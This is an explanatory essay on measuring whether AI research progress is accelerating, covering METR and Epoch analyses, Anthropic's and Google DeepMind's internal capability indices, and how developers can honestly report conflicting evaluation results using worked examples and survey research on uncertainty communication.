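Two evaluators could therefore use the same data and report a 70% speed-up or almost none. Every claim about acceleration needs a stated baseline.

METR's time horizon estimates are also becoming less reliable as models improve. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it used until this autumn, because few of the tasks are that long. METR (2026) reported in March that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models completed more of the suite. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction equals about 1.3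 months of progress. Changing the tasks made less difference. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite in January, the new horizons mostly fell within the old confidence intervals.

### Epoch's test on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves on each of four measures. The measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics tests, and another built from the machine-learning problems in WeirdML V2.

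One curve is a straight line, which represents a constant pace. Another is two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which write out long reasoning before they answer) and one for all others. A third is a line that may bend once. The other five curve upward by different amounts, and the most extreme reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can follow the ups and downs of past data closely even if they are only noise. Epoch therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted results they had not been fitted to, a method called expanding-window validation:

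1. Fit each curve to the results up to a cutoff date, which for the ECI was at first June 2024.
2. Use it to predict the results of the next six months, and record the size of the errors.
3. Add one more result to the fitting data and repeat.
4. Prefer the curve with the smallest average error.

Epoch then left out single results, or blocks of 10% of the data, to see whether the winner changed. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

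On the first three measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so the data support an acceleration but don't determine its exact size.

The agreement between these three measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the mathematics index and the ECI share some tests and all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

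On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch gives two possible explanations. One is that recent training did not target WeirdML's setting, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. If so, the measures disagree because WeirdML tests a skill that did not start improving faster. The other is noise, because the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

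A year of data can be too little to reliably detect even a doubling in the rate of progress. Suppose, hypothetically, that scores scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the estimated yearly rise would be 3.6 points for six evenly spaced releases over one year, and 1.4 points for twelve over the next two years. If the true rise doubled from 8 to 16 points a year between the two periods, a test at the 5% level would still miss the change about 45% of the time.

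Epoch's results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Testing more models from 2023 and 2024 on WeirdML V2, if they are still available, would establish the earlier pace more precisely. If the line stayed straight, evaluators could then give old and new models more attempts and better tools. If a sudden acceleration then appeared, it would suggest that the tight limits had been hiding it.

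### Anthropic's internal index

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used data that outsiders rarely see. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, but Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that AI companies have given it free access to their models.

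The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR compared its yearly rise since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
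| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval around 1.9 extends further upward than downward, as often happens with ratios when the denominator is uncertain. If the index now rises 28.5 points a year and used to rise 15, the ratio is 1.9. If the earlier rise was actually 19 points, the ratio is 1.5, and if it was 11, the ratio is 2.6.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and the assumed spread of task difficulty. Changing the assumed spread gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which is right.

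A point on Epoch's index may also represent different amounts of ability at different parts of the scale, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every capability measure has this problem. If a point in the range that Anthropic's newest models have reached represents only 0.58 times as much ability as a point lower down, a measured speed-up of 1.9 times is a true speed-up of 1.1 times. Adding more test questions of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty interval but would not show how much ability a point represents. All of METR's alternative estimates are above 1, which supports some acceleration, but an estimate of 1.1 with similar random error would be hard to distinguish from no change.

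Evaluators also have to distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, but one release adds an extra 6. The index gains 21 points that year, which looks like a pace 1.4 times as fast, but it gains only 15 the next year. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic introduced in 2026, scored so far above the earlier trend that its result could have been such a jump.

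Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a jump at Mythos with no change in pace was a defensible reading of the public models alone, but stopped being one when METR added unreleased models. The newer data also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well. dprkay also suggests that two of the unreleased models may be versions of models that Anthropic later published. If so, they add less information than independent models would. More releases will help distinguish a jump from a faster pace, because only a faster pace would keep widening the gap from the earlier trend.

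METR based its overall judgment on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but readers must take much of the reasoning on trust. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

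### One company or the whole field?

METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. In that case, 1.4 may be more accurate. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a less reliable measure of ability and the 1.4 figure less trustworthy.

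Both readings treat the gap as a measurement fault, but it could also be real. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment by separating the ECI results by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts started that year. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That speed-up was mainly at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, and the industry as a whole did not speed up twice.

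An invented pair of companies shows how this affects the combined trend. Company A improves by 16 points every year, having sped up before the period begins. Company B improves by 10 points in the first year and by 20 in each of the next two:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 130 | 146 | 162 | 178 |
| Company B | 130 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
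| Best model from either | 130 | 146 | 162 | 180 |

Company B's pace of improvement doubles after the first year, but the pace for the best score from either company increases by only 6%, from 16 points in the first year to an average of 17 points a year over the next two.

A change in the mix can also create the opposite impression, because a total can accelerate even if none of its parts does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, leading companies' total revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

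The set of models measured therefore best explains most of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4, although the way they were measured may contribute. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, internal and public results are only weakly linked because few tests and models appear in both. The summary also reports that most available benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

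Fitting a separate trend to each company's models, using the same tests and dates, would show how much of the gap comes from the mix of companies. To test METR's first interpretation, Anthropic could rerun its older models with current scaffolds and see whether their scores rise. To test the second, an independent evaluator could give every company's models newly written questions. If other developers' models lost more points than Anthropic's, their earlier scores probably depended more on tuning.

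### A steady index at Google DeepMind

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). The company found no significant speed-up in its own progress. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

This result doesn't contradict METR's, because one company can speed up while another doesn't. A steady line would also fit nostalgebraist's account if reasoning models had sped up DeepMind's progress before its index begins. But the two companies also used different indices, and METR's alternative analyses show that such choices can change one company's estimate from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of pace. The difference could also be due to chance, since a single model above the line could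 be the start of a faster trend, a one-time jump or a lucky result.

The set of models measured is again the most natural explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker here than for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4, which METR measured with one method. Settling this would require scoring both companies' releases on the same benchmarks, fitting them with the same curve and comparing the same periods. An evaluator could also mistake a longer delay before release for slower progress by dating one company's models from internal use and the other's from public release.

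### Tasks that need judgment

METR published a wider set of results on November 20, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In the rest of the title, they warn that these capabilities are becoming more difficult to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that capabilities continued to grow exponentially on some tasks but that models were weaker where the work required judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

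The coding and judgment results most likely differ because they measure different abilities. An agent can be excellent at meeting a clear specification and poor at deciding what is worth specifying. But these results show ability at one date, not how fast it is changing. If older models also produced no useful evaluations, every model would score zero, even if the newest designs were much closer to being useful. METR could check whether designs are improving by having its staff compare those from older and newer models without knowing which model wrote them. Rating the designs on a graded scale would show progress that a count of useful designs misses.

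Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR horizons from models' ECI scores and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal use and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap equals about 20 months of progress.

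A constant gap wouldn't affect the trend, because both horizons would still double at the same rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. The gap probably exists mainly because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. Its growth is harder to interpret, because employees may give better models harder or vaguer tasks of the same nominal length, which would lower success rates and hide progress. A company could check by saving a representative set of real tasks, with their original files, and running each new release on it. If the horizon on that fixed set also grew slowly, benchmarks would be overstating the pace of progress on practical work.

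### What caused the speed-up?

Anthropic's safety policy treats whether progress sped up and why as separate questions. Its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration has two conditions, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. First, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the increase came from AI automating the research, and not from more computing power or another input.

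Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version of the report. That estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

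The index can show roughly when a change began, but the cause is hard to identify because several possible causes arrived at about the same time. Epoch made this point about the 2024 break, when developers were expanding reinforcement learning, giving models more computing power for each answer and training them to write out their reasoning. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's later break. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

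If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 times the earlier pace and everything else adds 0.2 times. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times, AI's 80% share is only 0.32 times the earlier pace. AI's contribution is therefore uncertain as long as the size of the acceleration is, even if the 80% figure is right.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and many of the extra experiments may lead nowhere.

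Anthropic had earlier explained the gains behind Mythos Preview differently. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people responsible but said it could not publish the details. Its explanation is compatible with METR's, since the models available during that research were older and less capable than those Anthropic was using by October.

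nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at a time when coding agents were too weak for anyone to credit them with the change. Anthropic's pace later rose by a similar amount, so the same cause may have reached it about a year late. This objection accepts that Anthropic sped up and disputes only the reason. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle position: some of the faster progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find, and not from an increase in research effort.

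The similarity between the two breaks hints at a new training method, but AI assistance could have produced a speed-up of the same size by coincidence. If a new training method caused a single change of pace, Anthropic's index should rise in a roughly straight line after the break and eventually slow down as the method's easy gains run out. If AI assistance is the main cause and each better model speeds up research further, the line should keep bending upward. nostalgebraist considers it roughly straight so far, but there have been too few releases since the break to rule out a bend. Even a straight line wouldn't rule out AI assistance, because later improvements may be harder to find, which could cancel out the extra help.

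An experiment inside an AI company would measure AI's contribution to model improvement more directly than a trend line or a poll of employees. The company could randomly assign comparable research projects to teams with the newest model or an older one, give both groups the same computing budget, and measure how much each project improves the next model. An experiment with short projects would miss slow effects, such as a better choice of research direction.

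## How should conflicting results be explained to a reader?

Most people who read about a new release will never see the corrections behind its scores. They want to know whether the model is better, how sure the developer is, and why some results point the other way. A written account can answer these questions in five steps:

1. State the conclusion and its probability.
2. Show each instrument's results over time beside the combined trend, with intervals. A combined line on its own hides the disagreement.
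3. Name the instruments that disagree and the direction in which each is known to err.
4. Compare the size of the error with the gap. A grader that overrates release 4 by 2 points can explain 2 points of a 6-point gap, and the other 4 still need a cause.
5. Say what result would change the conclusion.

A conclusion can be right even when the published evidence for it is weak, so an explanation should assess the two separately. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it found the evidence in the report inadequate and relied partly on later evidence, including METR's own tests. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative, when missing results should be reported as missing.

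### Two surveys of American employment

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* is a good model for steps 2 to 4. Every month the agency measures employment with two surveys, one of about 60,000 households and one of about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, and the results sometimes diverge.

The page first explains that the household survey counts people, including farm workers and the self-employed, while the payroll survey counts jobs outside farming, so someone with two jobs counts twice. The agency then charts both surveys alongside a version of the household figures adjusted to the payroll definition. The adjusted line follows the payroll line much more closely, so readers can see how much of the gap comes from definitions. The agency also says that its adjustment is imperfect and in which direction it errs. For example,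 it adds a job for everyone with a second job, even if that job is self-employment, which makes the adjusted figure too high.

The agency prints, beside the definitions, how large a monthly change must be to be statistically significant at the 90% level, which is about 600,000 for the household survey and 136,000 for the payroll survey. Suppose the household survey shows a loss of 200,000 and the payroll survey a gain of 150,000. Chance could easily have produced this apparent contradiction, because the gap of 350,000 has a standard error of about 374,000.

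For longer divergences, the agency reports what it found about each suspected cause, including causes it could not confirm:

| Suspected cause | Finding |
|---|---|
| Population estimates that grew too slowly in the 1980s and 1990s | Contributed to the divergence |
| A longer delay in registering new businesses after the 2001 recession | Ruled out |
| Independent contractors whom the household survey recorded as employees after 2001 | Inconclusive |
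| Different reference periods in the two surveys | Effect unknown |

An AI developer could publish the same kind of table for leaked questions, new grader versions and changes in raters.

### METR's trials of AI coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) addresses a sharper conflict. In this METR trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although high benchmark scores had suggested that the tools would help. The developers had also expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

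Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for their result, including faults in the trial itself. They found evidence for 5, evidence against 6, and unclear or no evidence for 10. The developers' long experience with their own projects probably contributed, as did the AI's unreliable suggestions, fewer than 44% of which the developers accepted. Outdated models are an unlikely cause, because most participants used leading ones. Becker and colleagues warn readers not to rely on any single explanation, because the trial was too small to test so many.

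The paper also compares its trial with six earlier studies, in which AI raised speed or output by 21% to 65%. Some of those studies used artificial tasks. Others counted lines of code or proposed changes, which can increase without more useful work. None is known to have used a model as capable as GPT-4. These features could explain why the results differ, but the comparison doesn't establish which ones do. Finally, the paper lists conclusions readers should not draw, such as that AI fails to speed up most developers.

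METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) warned in February that these figures probably understate the benefit. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

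Selection of this kind makes AI look less helpful, so it can't explain why the estimate for returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speed-up. Chance might explain part of the change, since the original interval (2% to 39% more time) overlaps the new one. METR concludes that developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

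### Four verdicts

After these checks, the developer can give each disagreement one of four verdicts. The wording below uses results from the invented example where it can, while the last two rows use additional invented results:

| Verdict | Evidence needed | Model wording |
|---|---|---|
| No detectable conflict | After correction, the results differ by no more than chance would produce | "The benchmark score rose 3 points and the raters' score fell 2. Chance could explain the difference, but we could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more." |
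| Conflict explained by an instrument | A measured error large enough to account for the gap | "The automated grader's score rose 6 points because we had switched to a more lenient version. When the new version marked both releases, the score fell 0.7 points." |
| Different things measured | Different methods agree about each quality | "Release 4 is more often correct but writes less well. Raters and the automated grader both found this, so we report correctness and writing separately." |
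| Unexplained conflict | A gap larger than chance would produce, and checks that found no cause | "The benchmark score rose 8 points and the raters' score fell 7, which chance is unlikely to explain. We ruled out leaked questions and a change of raters. We don't know the cause, so we draw no overall conclusion." |

The middle two verdicts require more than a plausible explanation. If leaked questions could explain a conflict but nobody has measured their effect, the conflict is still unexplained. A developer who publishes a combined estimate anyway should use an interval that includes the between-instrument spread, τ, which will be large.

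Two evaluations can agree on one metric and not on another, so comparing them can require a separate conclusion for each metric. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) scores AI code-review tools in two ways. The first measures whether programmers act on a tool's suggestions in public projects. The second checks the suggestions against 136 problems that experts identified in 50 proposed code changes. The two methods rank 11 tools similarly by precision, the share of suggestions that are useful (correlation 0.69). They show no agreement on F1, a score that also penalises missed problems (−0.05), although with 11 tools the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.6.

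Zhang and colleagues trace the disagreements to three causes:

- Programmers fix the problems that matter to them, while experts list everything they find, so the instruments partly measure different things.
- The experts' list is incomplete. At least three tools raised the same concern in 41 cases that the list omits, which makes the tools' precision look too low.
- Two thirds of the public data on one tool, Qodo, came from an old version that scored 13 points lower. Leaving Qodo out raises the correlation for precision from 0.69 to 0.78.

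The Qodo check is the most convincing of these because it measures how much of the disagreement the suspected cause accounts for.

### Shortcuts that mislead readers

Counting how many instruments show an improvement ignores their precision. In the invented example, two of the three corrected changes are negative, but the pooled change is positive because the benchmark suite is much more precise. Counting significant results is no better. Suppose a release improved and each instrument has a 40% chance of detecting it. If their errors are independent, a majority will detect the improvement only 35% of the time with three instruments and 27% with nine, so adding instruments makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

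Reporting only the favourable evaluation misleads readers even if every number is accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which every vendor that published a benchmark of code reviewers ranked first on its own benchmark. The choice of metric also leaves room to pick a favourable result. Zhang and colleagues ranked 15 tools by five measures that weight precision and missed problems differently, and 10 of the tools made the top five on at least one measure.

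Looking for faults only in unwelcome results biases the trend upward, even if every reason for discarding a result is sound. Suppose nothing has changed between releases and each instrument's measured change has a standard error of 3 points. If the developer finds a reason to discard half of the declines and never questions a gain, the remaining results will average +0.8 points, which adds up to a false gain of 4 points over five releases. The developer therefore has to run the same checks on gains, such as the automated grader's 6-point rise in the example, which turned out to be false.

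Readers can't act on "mixed results" without knowing why the results conflict, because each reason calls for a different response. If chance could explain the gap, the developer needs more data. If an instrument is faulty, the developer has to fix it. If the instruments measure different things, customers can choose the result that matters for their work. If the conflict is unexplained, it needs to be investigated.

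The best protection against these mistakes is to fix the rules before anyone scores the new release. The developer should write down:

- the instruments, their versions and their weights, including the prior for τ;
- the rules for excluding failed runs, missing answers and faulty questions;
- the checks that every instrument will undergo, whichever way its result points;
- the smallest difference that would matter to users.

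Unexpected problems may still force the developer to change a rule after seeing the scores. The account should then give the result under both the old and the new rule.

### Does stating uncertainty reduce trust?

A developer may worry that reporting an honest interval will make readers trust it less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. Online participants read a short text about a topic such as unemployment or migration. Some saw only a number, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a sentence saying it could be higher or lower.

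The table shows the pooled effects from the online experiments, compared with the number alone. They are differences in average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings (d):

| Rating | Number with a range | Number with a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

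Giving a numerical range reduced readers' trust in the number slightly and their trust in its source hardly at all, while a vague sentence about the uncertainty reduced trust more. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% had no detectable effect on their trust in the number or in the statisticians, though these readers had chosen to take part.

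But readers may not understand what a range implies. Halving or doubling its width made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed, and the word "estimated" alone did not make it seem uncertain. An explanation should therefore state what the range implies, for example that the new release could be worse.

Later work mostly agrees. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues showed 10,519 people in 12 countries a figure for how many older COVID-19 patients need hospital care. Giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A sentence about "some uncertainty" lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider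 and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

Conflicting instruments may be harder to explain than a range. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), but reporting a lack of consensus made attitudes slightly less favourable (d = −0.12). Readers might react to disagreeing instruments as they do to disagreeing experts, which is a reason to explain the disagreement, not just report it. Saying that such disagreements are normal may also help. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes some evidence that such a message offsets the loss of credibility, but notes that the studies don't firmly establish cause and effect.

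False certainty can also reduce trust later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a new vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective, and the rest read that it was between 50% and 70% effective. At first, both groups trusted the official equally. They then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%, and trust fell further among those who had read the certain version (d = 0.34). The uncertain version also explained why the official couldn't be more precise, so either that explanation or the range itself, though wrong, could have limited the loss of trust. A developer faces a similar risk whenever the next evaluation could contradict its last claim.

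### A finished account

Here is how the developer in the invented example could explain its results to customers:

> Release 4 is probably slightly better than release 3, with a chance of about three in four. We estimate a gain of 1 point out of 100, but the true change could be anything from a 4-point loss to a 6-point gain. The evidence for a gain comes from our benchmark, where release 4 answered more questions correctly. Human raters and our automated grader scored it slightly lower, but chance could explain those declines. The grader first showed a 6-point rise because we had switched to a more lenient version, so we corrected its scores. The benchmark questions may have leaked into release 4's training data. We are writing new ones, and if the gain disappears, we will withdraw this conclusion.

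| Test | Change in points | 95% interval | What to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | +3.0 | −0.1 to +6.1 | Questions may have leaked |
| Automated grader | −1.2 | −9.5 to +7.0 | +6.0 before correction |
| Human raters | −2.0 | −11.1 to +7.1 | Only 400 answers per release |
| Combined | +1.4 | −3.6 to +5.6 | Allows for differences between tests |

The conclusion comes first because some customers will read no further. Its probability, 76% before rounding, is from the pooled result that allows for instruments to differ by more than chance. The estimate comes with a range, which includes the words "4-point loss" so that readers know the release could be worse.

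The sentence about the benchmark shows that the evidence of improvement comes from one instrument. The sentence about the raters and the grader reports the unwelcome results and says there is no detectable conflict. Customers who saw the earlier 6-point figure would wonder why it was gone, so the account explains the correction, even though the correction removes good news.

The explanation includes the possible leak because it is the main threat to the conclusion and nobody has measured its effect. In the last sentence, the developer commits to a test. If the new questions were as precise as the old ones and showed no gain, the probability of improvement would fall to about 40%, and the developer could no longer say that release 4 is probably better.
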